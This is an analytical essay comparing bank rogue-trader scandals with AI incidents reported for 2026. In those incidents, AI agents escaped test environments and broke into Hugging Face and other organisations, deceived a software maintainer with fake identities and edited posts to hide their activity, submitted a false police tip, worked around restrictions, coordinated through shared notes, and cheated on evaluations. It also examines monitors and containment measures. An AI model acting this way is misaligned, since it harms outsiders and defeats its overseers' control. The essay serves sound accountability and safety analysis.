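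Others think OpenAI's critics are missing how unusual the agents' conduct was. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the attack the first publicly known case of a system of autonomous AI agents designing and carrying out such an operation, and argues that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what this implied. The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

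The reviewers' evidence gives this reply some support. OpenAI had given the agents separate tasks, but they divided up work and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part. An investigator who treats this as an ordinary software failure may recommend better network barriers and overlook the training that encouraged agents to co-operate and keep trying.

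Explaining the agents' conduct need not excuse OpenAI, because the company's own decisions account for much of it. OpenAI chose the training and the impossible tasks, and it decided how long the agents could work. Nguyen and colleagues are right to worry about an inquiry that stops at the models' motives. To stop the run on 27 June, staff did not need to know why the agents were communicating. By July, OpenAI employees had already seen agents get around the same kinds of restriction, so the conduct was not wholly new to the company.

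### The dismissed researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

Korbak said that OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's e-mail. She said that she had once needed that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department had not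 done so.

OpenAI gave another explanation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. It told NPR, for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. That seems to imply their work with the group was at least part of the complaint.

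The public cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published details of the violations, and nobody has independently confirmed what the researchers say managers told them. METR declined to comment. The evidence doesn't yet justify Nguyen and colleagues in calling the dismissals "telling", because a company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss somebody who has also raised awkward concerns.

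In a joint letter, the three warned that the dismissals were discouraging colleagues from speaking openly and might give OpenAI an excuse to restrict outside reviewers. OpenAI replied that it still supported outside reviews. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. In May and June, employees noticed signs that OpenAI's leaders needed to know about. Even if the company is right about the violations, it will receive fewer reports of such signs if staff think reporting them is dangerous.

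### The state and federal inquiries

Official investigators may learn more than the invited reviewers could. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 24 August (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). Two days later, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that other state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents.

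California then also subpoenaed OpenAI. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* links the subpoena to a series of incidents, while Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes a broader investigation into cybersecurity risks from the company's models. Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware had served a subpoena too. Delaware's Department of Justice had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier.

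Nguyen and colleagues' list, compiled in early November, also includes inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, Montana and Florida. They noted that almost everything known about the incident still came from OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and Redwood. No official inquiry had yet published an account to compare with OpenAI's, whereas the inquiries into Barings and UBS eventually did.

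The most useful evidence would be the messages staff exchanged around 26 May, 27 June and 7 July. They could show whether anyone argued for stopping the agents, and who overruled or ignored that person. A criminal case would still need a person who knowingly broke in, as the cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

### The August pause and the new rules

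In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error to earn rewards) on the latest models it planned to release, and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August.

OpenAI also now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model involved in the incident, use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

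This may be the most important reform, because staff who are unsure now need a reason to let an evaluation continue. On 27 June, the evaluation continued because nobody thought the evidence justified stopping it. The rule still depends on the monitors sending an alert and on staff not dismissing it too easily, so OpenAI is also working on systems that would stop a run if nobody responds.

OpenAI also promised to address the gaps between teams by defining which kinds of misconduct staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who decides on pauses and restarts. Outsiders had reason to wonder whether it was also weakening its safety organisation. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said it had made only one leadership change, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness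 team*.

OpenAI's technical report also describes stronger barriers around the agents. High-risk code from models must now run in isolated virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls. This code may not reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a cached service that some tasks need. OpenAI designed these barriers assuming that agents may defeat any one of them. On 7 July, by contrast, it had restarted the evaluations after repairs to a single service.

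In August, OpenAI was still developing some of the tools it had promised: automated tests in which its own models check the barriers, and a system for finding and halting evaluations anywhere in the company. It also planned to test models for misaligned behaviour throughout their development, including models that only its staff use. Those tests would cover the research model behind the intrusion, which OpenAI never planned to release. A halt system would have helped in June only if somebody had ordered a halt, and the responders who had traced the alert advised against one.

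## Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, 2026: when developer and tester are different bodies

OpenAI both trained the agents that broke into Hugging Face and ran the test they escaped from. A few days after it announced this, agents attacked outsiders during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI had given a hacking exercise to Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Because the developer and the tester were different bodies, each could point to the other's part in the attack, either Anthropic's training of the model or AISI's setup of the test.

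### The attack on a software project

The exercise used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff made 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Mythos 5. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 from Mythos 5.

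Most of them belonged to one long effort by a single agent. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to argue for its code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people files and messages designed to get them to run malicious code. Another agent left public notes offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used them. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. But AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the attack from succeeding.

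On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but by then agents had been acting outside the exercise for up to three days. The agent had tried to deceive the maintainer about who it was, but AISI had a record of what it was doing, which nobody was reading at the time.

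### What each body controlled

| What mattered | Who controlled it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic | The model was willing to deceive and attack people to finish a task |
| Filters against hacking | Anthropic built them and let AISI switch them off | AISI switched them off |
| Internet access | AISI | AISI left it open so that agents could download tools |
| The task and its limits | AISI | AISI did not forbid attacks on outsiders, and errors in some prompts made the task look impossible by legitimate means |
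| Monitoring during the test | AISI | AISI relied on general security monitoring, not on a system that watched the agents |

AISI controlled more of these precautions than Anthropic did, and any one of those it controlled might have prevented the attack or cut it short. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It also said that explicit limits had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

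AISI had recent reasons to doubt that assumption. On 21 July it had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested had cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a third party, but it suggests that a model may not respect limits nobody has spelled out. OpenAI announced its own incident the same day.

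Anthropic's first response emphasised the test's parameters, which it said were "not representative of any of our production models", according to the technology website tbreak. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted Anthropic's call for a "broader conversation" about how to evaluate agents safely. Most customers get a model with the filters on, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* pointed out that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 without them to invited organisations. Later in August, Anthropic said it was still developing safety practices for those organisations.

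### Replaying the attack

AISI then investigated how far the model itself was to blame. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the moment just before the agent submitted its malicious code. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, an agent on a long task regularly summarises its work so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real.

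They let Mythos 5 continue the task from each edited summary, while another program simulated the responses so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they gave Mythos 5 the same summaries and asked whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

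A lack of information therefore cannot fully explain the attack. Mythos 5 could draw the right conclusion from the evidence when asked, but the same evidence did not change what it did. The explicit prohibition, however, stopped it in 22 of 25 samples, and AISI had given no such instruction in July. An instruction at the start of the task might have worked better than one inserted when the agent was about to attack. But an instruction that may fail 12 per cent of the time is not enough on its own.

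Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its reasoning favoured whatever conclusion let it carry on. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent too. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have such a file too. The clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found all supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

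In a second experiment, the researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Because every model faced the same scenarios, differences between them are better evidence about the models than about the set-up:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32 per cent |
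| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7 per cent |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1 per cent |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3 per cent |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0 per cent |

The gap between Mythos 5 and most of the others is too large for the test alone to explain. The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are harder to interpret, because the possibility of an alignment test came up much more often in their runs. It came up in only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether better training or greater awareness of testing explains the improvement, which AISI's experiment cannot settle. GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain for a related reason, because its reasoning in 89 per cent of runs stated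 that the responses it received were fake.

AISI could measure what Mythos 5 did but not trace the cause, because it had no access to Anthropic's training data. Before release, Anthropic had described Mythos 5's behaviour as "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8. A tester who relied on that comparison would have had little reason to expect Mythos 5 to be so much more likely to attack outsiders.

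### Anthropic's own incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In the most damaging case, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of customer or business data. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

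All three exercises came from Irregular, an outside firm that builds such tests. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two firms. The instructions also did not define which systems the models could attack. Irregular made the same mistake with some of OpenAI's models, which then hacked a real target, according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*.

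Anthropic might have been able to help AISI by warning it. It stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, including the one with Mythos 5. AISI's agents began their attacks on 25 July. Anthropic said that it notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, but did not mention warning other testers. It had only a day to warn AISI and was still working out what had happened, but when a developer learns that its model has attacked a real company, everyone else testing that model urgently needs to know.

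In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). It thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they reached was simulated. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that judgement and admitted it had been too quick to treat the models' statements as proof of what they believed.

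The company had by then run experiments similar to AISI's. Making it more obvious to Mythos 5 that the internet was real did not meaningfully change its conduct until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that read the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that its models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and that its audits before release had not revealed anything so severe. It also disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, which its first search had missed.

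### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described less serious conduct. Claude models had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got around restrictions on data and on their own web tools. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic named none of the organisations, partly at their request, and said the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

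The Philadelphia police identified themselves as the department whose website Claude Haiku 4.5 had used to submit a false tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the model filled in a form about unsolved murders on 18 July. "I may have information regarding this case," the model wrote, adding that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields empty, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam, so no detective received it.

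CBS News reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, more than two months after the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Their complaint is fair, because they had no other way to find out that the tip was false, and a more convincing one could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

Anthropic attributed most of the conduct in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". That describes the Philadelphia case poorly. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Many web pages contain forms, so somebody should have expected the model to submit one. The model used no advanced hacking ability, and blocking submissions to live sites would have prevented the incident.

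### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). It announced broader changes on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026). A new monitor watches high-risk tests as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

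Anthropic also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules. They should normally run tests without internet access, check the isolation before each test, and confirm that the task can be solved. They should also state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). This is sensible because a description may turn out to be false, as it did in Irregular's tests, and the model then has no instruction to follow.

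The August post also contains evidence about training that only Anthropic could have supplied. In the spring, Anthropic had been creating training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks, including some that rewarded cheating. After that, human reviewers still sometimes dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms and left faulty tasks in use. Anthropic suspects that such faults contributed to the break-ins, but it has not found a single root cause.

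AISI made similar changes to its tests. It paused its riskiest evaluations, then resumed most of its work around 1 October after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes these changes and says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That principle makes the tester responsible for containment even when the developer has supplied a badly behaved model.

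### "A severe form of dishonesty"

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". A bank that calls its trader dishonest distances itself from him, but Anthropic was criticising a product it had trained and was still supplying to customers, so the phrase is partly an admission. It also gives those customers useful information. Anyone planning to let an agent work unsupervised needs to know that it may invent people to get its way, and they could not learn that from "unintended actions", the phrase in the title of the October report.

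The same phrase can mislead if it replaces an account of the test. A reader who learns only that the model was dishonest may not ask why it could reach the maintainer. Anthropic did state in the assessment that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the filters were off. Without those facts, the word "dishonesty" would make the model sound like the only culprit, when its dishonesty was one cause among several.

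Blaming the set-up can be just as self-serving. In July Anthropic blamed an "operational failure", an explanation that protected the reputation of its models and that it later had to correct. The company also promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which commits it to the work without quite admitting fault. When developer and tester are separate, each tends to benefit from criticism of the part the other controlled, whether the model or the test. Readers have most reason to be sceptical when a body's explanation covers only the other's part. AISI did better in August, when it listed its own mistakes before it had studied the model's.

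"Dishonesty" also suggests that the model knew it was deceiving a real person, but AISI could not establish what Mythos 5 understood at each point. Describing what the agent did is safer. It created false identities and altered its posts when challenged, whatever it had concluded about the maintainer.

Commentators chose very different subjects for their sentences. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that it was AISI "who accidentally attacked other companies", which puts the operator first but leaves out that Anthropic made the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* summed up Anthropic's own incidents as "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." That sentence mentions neither Anthropic nor Irregular, and it repeats the claim about the model's beliefs that Anthropic had just withdrawn. Moon's (2026) headline,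 *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, is much blunter than Anthropic's "unintended model actions", which describes the company's state of mind but not what the model did.

### What only the firm could know

Anthropic deserves substantial credit for its disclosures. Neither of the two organisations it reached in July had noticed the break-ins, and the Philadelphia police had not noticed the false tip. If Anthropic had kept quiet, the public would probably never have connected these events with its models. It also published a lightly redacted record of Mythos 5's attack with the malicious software, so outsiders could check the company's interpretation. AISI published a detailed technical report within about a week of discovering its own incident.

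A company that finds, selects and describes its own incidents has much control over what everyone else learns. Anthropic found the January break-in only because it was collecting records for METR, the nonprofit that had also reviewed OpenAI's agents. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported no other cases of similar or greater severity. Anthropic set that threshold itself, and a false tip to the police would presumably have fallen below it.

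METR's new review may be a better check than its work at OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks, gave METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed employees to share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts of its test.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so Anthropic lacked some of the evidence it needed to find out whether anyone had misused the models.

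## What the cases share and where the comparison fails

The answers to the three questions about authority, concealment and prevention vary widely from case to case:

| Case | Did the firm authorise the conduct? | Was it out of the firm's sight? | Could the firm have prevented or limited the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barings | No | Partly: Leeson hid the account, but London saw his demands for cash | Yes, probably until the end of January 1995 |
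| Société Générale | No, though managers tolerated smaller bets | Mostly: managers did not know the positions, but controllers kept finding discrepancies | Yes, from spring 2007 |
| UBS | No, though managers let some breaches of limits pass | Partly: Adoboli hid his positions, but not those breaches or his desk's revenue | Yes, in June and July 2011 |
| Morgan Stanley | No | Yes, on the available evidence | Unclear: no trial or inquiry tested its controls |
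| Knight Capital | Nobody chose the trades | No | Yes, with a second check or an automatic cap |
| Air Canada | The chatbot contradicted the airline's policy | No | Probably, but the airline gave no evidence of its precautions |
| xAI | No, by its own account | Unclear | Probably, after a similar change in February 2025 |
| Amazon | Engineers let the tool make changes, but it reportedly chose to delete the environment | No | Yes, with narrower permissions or a second approval |
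| OpenAI | No, though it has not published its exact instructions | Mostly not: staff had seen earlier misconduct | Yes, by stopping on 27 June or not restarting on 7 July |
| Anthropic's own tests | No, though the instructions did not define the targets | Only because nobody was reading the records | Yes, by cutting off the internet |
| AISI | No, though it had not forbidden attacks on outsiders | Only because nobody was reading the records | Yes, by restricting internet access |

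Hardly any of these firms had approved the harmful act. Neither Barings, which ignored months of warnings, nor Morgan Stanley, which prosecutors praised, had done so. Proof that a firm did not authorise an act is therefore poor evidence that it was blameless. The firms' efforts to prevent the harm distinguish the cases far better, and only Morgan Stanley has a serious argument that it took reasonable care.

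The main difference between the traders and the AI agents is concealment. Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli filled their banks' records with false entries, while the agents mostly left usable records that nobody was reading. Some agents did deceive, but mainly to fool a scoring program or a software maintainer. A developer therefore has a weaker excuse than a bank for not knowing what its agents were doing, although it may have so many transcripts that only software can read them all.

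### Warnings, profits and partial repairs

Warnings went unheeded for different reasons. Junior staff at UBS, and perhaps the OpenAI team that first saw the message board, lacked the power to act on them. The Barings executives who knew that about £50 million was missing, and the supervisor who congratulated Adoboli on a breach, had that power but either did not want to use it or saw no need. At Knight, nobody read the warnings. An escalation rule would help worried junior staff reach someone with authority, but it would do little if that person was content with what was happening.

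Some firms have resisted warnings. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec describes one case in *The Return of the Rogue*. In 2004, National Australia Bank announced that it had lost A$360 million through four currency traders. Two years earlier, another bank had questioned the size and risk of National Australia Bank's trades. National Australia Bank replied that the other bank did not understand the trades, and threatened to stop dealing with it if its concerns leaked.

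Good results discouraged questions at Barings. According to Human Factors 101, Leeson's supposed profits made up £28.5 million of the group's £37 million operating profit in 1994. About half of profits went into the bonus pool, and bonuses made up three-quarters of directors' pay, so the people best placed to question Leeson stood to lose income by doing so.

Joseph Jett's reported profits at the American firm Kidder Peabody were even less plausible. Krawiec notes that before Jett arrived, the firm's record annual profit from his kind of bond trading was $15 million. He reported more than that in each of four months, and Kidder made him its "Man of the Year" for 1993. The reported profits came from a flaw in the accounting system and hid real losses of about $75 million.

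Kerviel is a partial exception, because he hid his largest gains to avoid questions. The pattern fits the AI cases less well. OpenAI's responders may have taken signs of hacking as proof that a hacking test was working, but they could have made that mistake without anyone profiting from it.

Controllers who served the people they were supposed to control also appear mainly in the bank cases. The most extreme example in Krawiec's article is John Rusnak, a currency trader in Baltimore who lost $691 million for Allied Irish Banks. He berated back-office staff, threatened to have them fired, and persuaded them that some of his invented trades needed no confirmation. Nothing published so far suggests that OpenAI's responders depended in this way on the team running the evaluation. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some alarms about training tasks, but people can make that mistake without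 being loyal to those they check.

The best-supported pattern in both the trading and the AI cases is that work continued or resumed after a partial repair. UBS declared its controls fixed in 2010, Knight repaired one system after its accident with test data, and OpenAI restarted its evaluations after closing one route out. Each firm treated the repair of one weakness as evidence about the others. Similarly, in May 2002 a committee of National Australia Bank's board discussed the losses at Allied Irish Banks and concluded that National Australia's own risk measures protected it. Yet the bank distrusted its main risk measure so much that it let its currency traders exceed the limits based on it. AISI is an exception, because it tightened its controls before resuming most of its tests.

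Firms also often set the scope of their own inquiries. OpenAI decided what its outside reviewers would examine, and Société Générale's inspectors confined their findings about failures to one desk and its surroundings. Compliance Week reported that some UBS shareholders objected to the chairman of the risk committee leading the internal review, because his committee had presided over the alleged failure. Barings is the clearest exception, perhaps because the bank had collapsed and could no longer negotiate terms.

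A firm can still investigate itself honestly. Société Générale's inspectors withdrew an accusation against Kerviel, and Anthropic withdrew its first excuse. A greater danger than dishonesty is that nobody examines the senior people who approved the work.

### Who gains from blaming one person

Crane and Matten (2011), writing about UBS, called the rogue-trader narrative a "seductive" way to make sense of such events. It has an identifiable villain and implies that the firm can solve the problem by removing him. In *Accounting for Greed* (2000), Krawiec argues instead that rogue trading continues, even at firms that spend millions trying to prevent it, because managers tolerate some of it. They do so, in her account, because the conditions that produce rogue traders also produce profitable ones.

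Krawiec's argument has three parts. First, a trader who exceeds a risk limit may earn more for the firm and its managers as well as for himself, so they have a reason to look away while he is winning. Second, managers who hired and promoted him may find it hard to admit a mistake. She cites an experiment in which people gave more money to a failing division if they had made the original decision to fund it. Third, trading firms deliberately encourage greed, risk-taking and independence. Salomon Brothers tried to change those incentives by paying up to half of some employees' salaries and bonuses in shares they could not sell for five years. Twenty of its 200 managing directors left, and the firm abandoned the plan.

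The cases support a modest version of Krawiec's theory. Société Générale tolerated Kerviel's same-day bets, and UBS rewarded a trader who had broken its rules. But Krawiec also suggests that some managers' claims of surprise are so hard to believe that those managers must have co-operated in at least some of the gambles. The French appeal court rejected that inference about Kerviel's largest positions, and managers who did not know about his profits could hardly have been tempted by them. Krawiec presented her theory as preliminary and called for empirical tests.

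Krawiec, in *Organizational Misconduct*, also asks who benefits when the law treats wrongdoing as the work of deviant employees. If a firm can reduce its liability by having a compliance programme, it may prefer buying one to changing a profitable business. Lawyers, consultants and compliance staff gain work and status from these programmes. American business groups lobbied for sentencing rules that gave credit for them. Krawiec cites several large studies that found more misconduct at firms with the kinds of programme courts reward. That does not prove the programmes are useless, since firms with more trouble may be more likely to adopt them.

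She does not name regulators among the beneficiaries, but they can have similar interests. A regulator that missed the warnings looks better if the culprit was an unusually clever liar, and a settlement spares it a long investigation. After the scandal over bankers' manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, defence solicitors complained in Lawyer Monthly that banks hired law firms to investigate and then to negotiate both the penalty and the "narrative" with the regulator. Some traders described in the resulting notices objected that they had been unable to respond. The solicitors had an interest in making this complaint, but there is a real risk that the bank and the regulator will agree on an account that blames someone who took no part in the negotiations.

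Later research has moved further from the idea of the lone trader. *Behavioural patterns in rogue trading* examines Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli using control balance theory, a theory of crime which predicts that people are more likely to break rules when they have much more or much less control over others than others have over them. Leeson is an obvious candidate because he ran the office that was supposed to check him. Rafeld and colleagues argue that no trader in a bank acts purely alone, because the front, middle and back offices all handle the trades. This is a good answer to a bank that describes its trader as a solitary genius. But a clerk who unknowingly processes a false trade is not an accomplice, so the argument is stronger as a criticism of the bank's controls than of its staff.

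Other scholars warn against blaming firms too readily. *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad—Worse, It's Too Narrow* (2021) asks how plausible it is to say that a company committed a rogue employee's crime when managers had "diligently and aggressively" tried to prevent it. This is a fair objection to automatic criminal guilt, and Morgan Stanley is the obvious example. But the objection does not help a firm that merely claims its managers were diligent.

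### The warnings that came to nothing

All of this evidence has a serious weakness because inquiries work backwards from a disaster. They find the warnings that preceded it but do not count the identical warnings that had innocent explanations. Without that count, nobody can say how alarming a given warning should have been.

Krawiec acknowledges that cancelled trades are inevitable and that a trader who refuses holidays may simply be keen. She also cites a conversation between a trader and a risk manager imagined by Rick Bookstaber, a writer on financial risk. The risk manager is at a disadvantage partly because most legitimate worries do not end in disaster, so he will usually turn out to have been wrong. She answers that a bank should investigate when several warning signs appear together.

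Combining warning signs makes a rogue trader easier to find. Suppose one of a bank's 1,000 traders is hiding losses, and his records show a sign, such as frequent cancellations, that also appears in the records of 5 per cent of honest traders. Checking for that sign alone would flag about 51 people, 50 of them innocent. If he also shows a second, unrelated sign that is just as common, only two or three innocent traders will have both. After a third such sign, he is probably the only one left. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because a careless but honest trader may show several signs. But Société Générale and UBS each had many signs about one trader and never put them together.

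Hindsight creates a separate problem, because people who know an outcome tend to think it was predictable. Kamin and Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) by asking volunteers about a city's precautions against flooding. About three-quarters of those who judged the risk in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify a further precaution. Most of those who knew that a flood had followed thought the city was negligent for not taking it. Judges and regulators who read about OpenAI's message board now face a similar temptation.

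These objections are a strong answer to criticism over a single discrepancy in Kerviel's accounts, but a weak one where a check was easy. If a telephone call to the other bank would expose a false trade worth billions, it is worth making even if 50 of every 51 such calls find nothing. The objections are weakest where the firm already had proof that something had gone wrong, as OpenAI did when it restarted its evaluations.

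The public record of rogue trading is also incomplete because, as Krawiec points out, usually only losses become public. There are presumably successful rogue traders whom nobody has heard of, so the known cases may exaggerate how often rogue trading ends in ruin and understate how often it happens. Public knowledge of AI incidents has a similar gap because it depends heavily on what developers look for and disclose.

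Developers could do more than banks to fill that gap. They often keep transcripts of both uneventful and disastrous runs, and software can search them. Anthropic initially found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. A developer could use the same kind of search to count how often agents communicated without permission and then did nothing worse. The decision to let OpenAI's evaluation continue in June would look more reasonable if this had happened hundreds of times, and less reasonable if it had almost never happened.

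### Where traders and models differ

Punishment can deter a trader but not a model, although a developer can retrain or withdraw the model. The lack of deterrence strengthens the case for holding the firm responsible, since penalties can influence only the people and companies behind the model. But banks could never rely on deterrence alone to control traders either. Krawiec argues that an unprofitable trader is likely to lose his job or bonus anyway, so he risks little extra by gambling unless the loss is enormous.

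The developer also shapes what a model is inclined to do. A bank chooses its traders and pays them to take risks, but it does not create their characters. OpenAI trained its research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and some of its training rewarded rule-breaking. This strengthens the case against the developer. It also closely resembles Krawiec's argument about trading floors, that the same trait makes an agent useful and hard to contain. The case against a business that only buys access to a model is weaker on this point, because it did not train the model.

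Developers can also study a model in ways that no bank could study Leeson. AISI returned Mythos 5 to the moment before its attack and ran it again with different information. A firm that can run such experiments before an accident has less excuse for being surprised by one. The experiments are less useful if models recognise tests and behave better in them.

Copies of a model can act together and very fast. Rafeld and colleagues found that the typical rogue trader went undetected for more than two and a half years. The intrusion into Hugging Face took about three days and involved about 700 agents. Such speed makes it harder to blame staff for failing to react once an attack had begun, but easier to blame the firm for not setting automatic limits beforehand. Knight's 45-minute trading failure had already shown why such limits matter.

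Because the agents are copies of one model, a developer that catches one escaping learns something about all of them, especially those with similar tasks, whereas a bank that catches one trader lying learns little about the honesty of the others. A developer that lets the other copies continue is therefore more clearly at fault than a bank that fails to suspect a second trader.

One traditional safeguard transfers poorly to AI agents for the same reason. Banks make traders take holidays because a fraud that needs daily attention may come to light while they are away. McCallum suggests that firms could clear an agent's memory from time to time or replace the agent with a new one. This might stop an agent from building on its own false records. But agents at OpenAI and AISI left notes that other agents found, so a firm would also have to find and remove whatever the old agent left behind.

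The victims differ too. The traders' banks bore most of the losses themselves, while the AI agents attacked outsiders such as Hugging Face and a volunteer's software project. This is probably the strongest reason to hold AI firms more strictly responsible than the banks, because a firm has less reason to prevent mistakes when the harm falls on others. The outsiders had not chosen the test, did not share in its benefits and could not supervise the agents.

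The distinction is not absolute. Krawiec notes that trading losses can also hurt employees, creditors, suppliers and customers, but adds that an ordinary failed product can do the same. The known harm from the AI incidents has also been far smaller than the banks' losses. That is a reason for smaller payments, but it does not make the firm less responsible for the harm.

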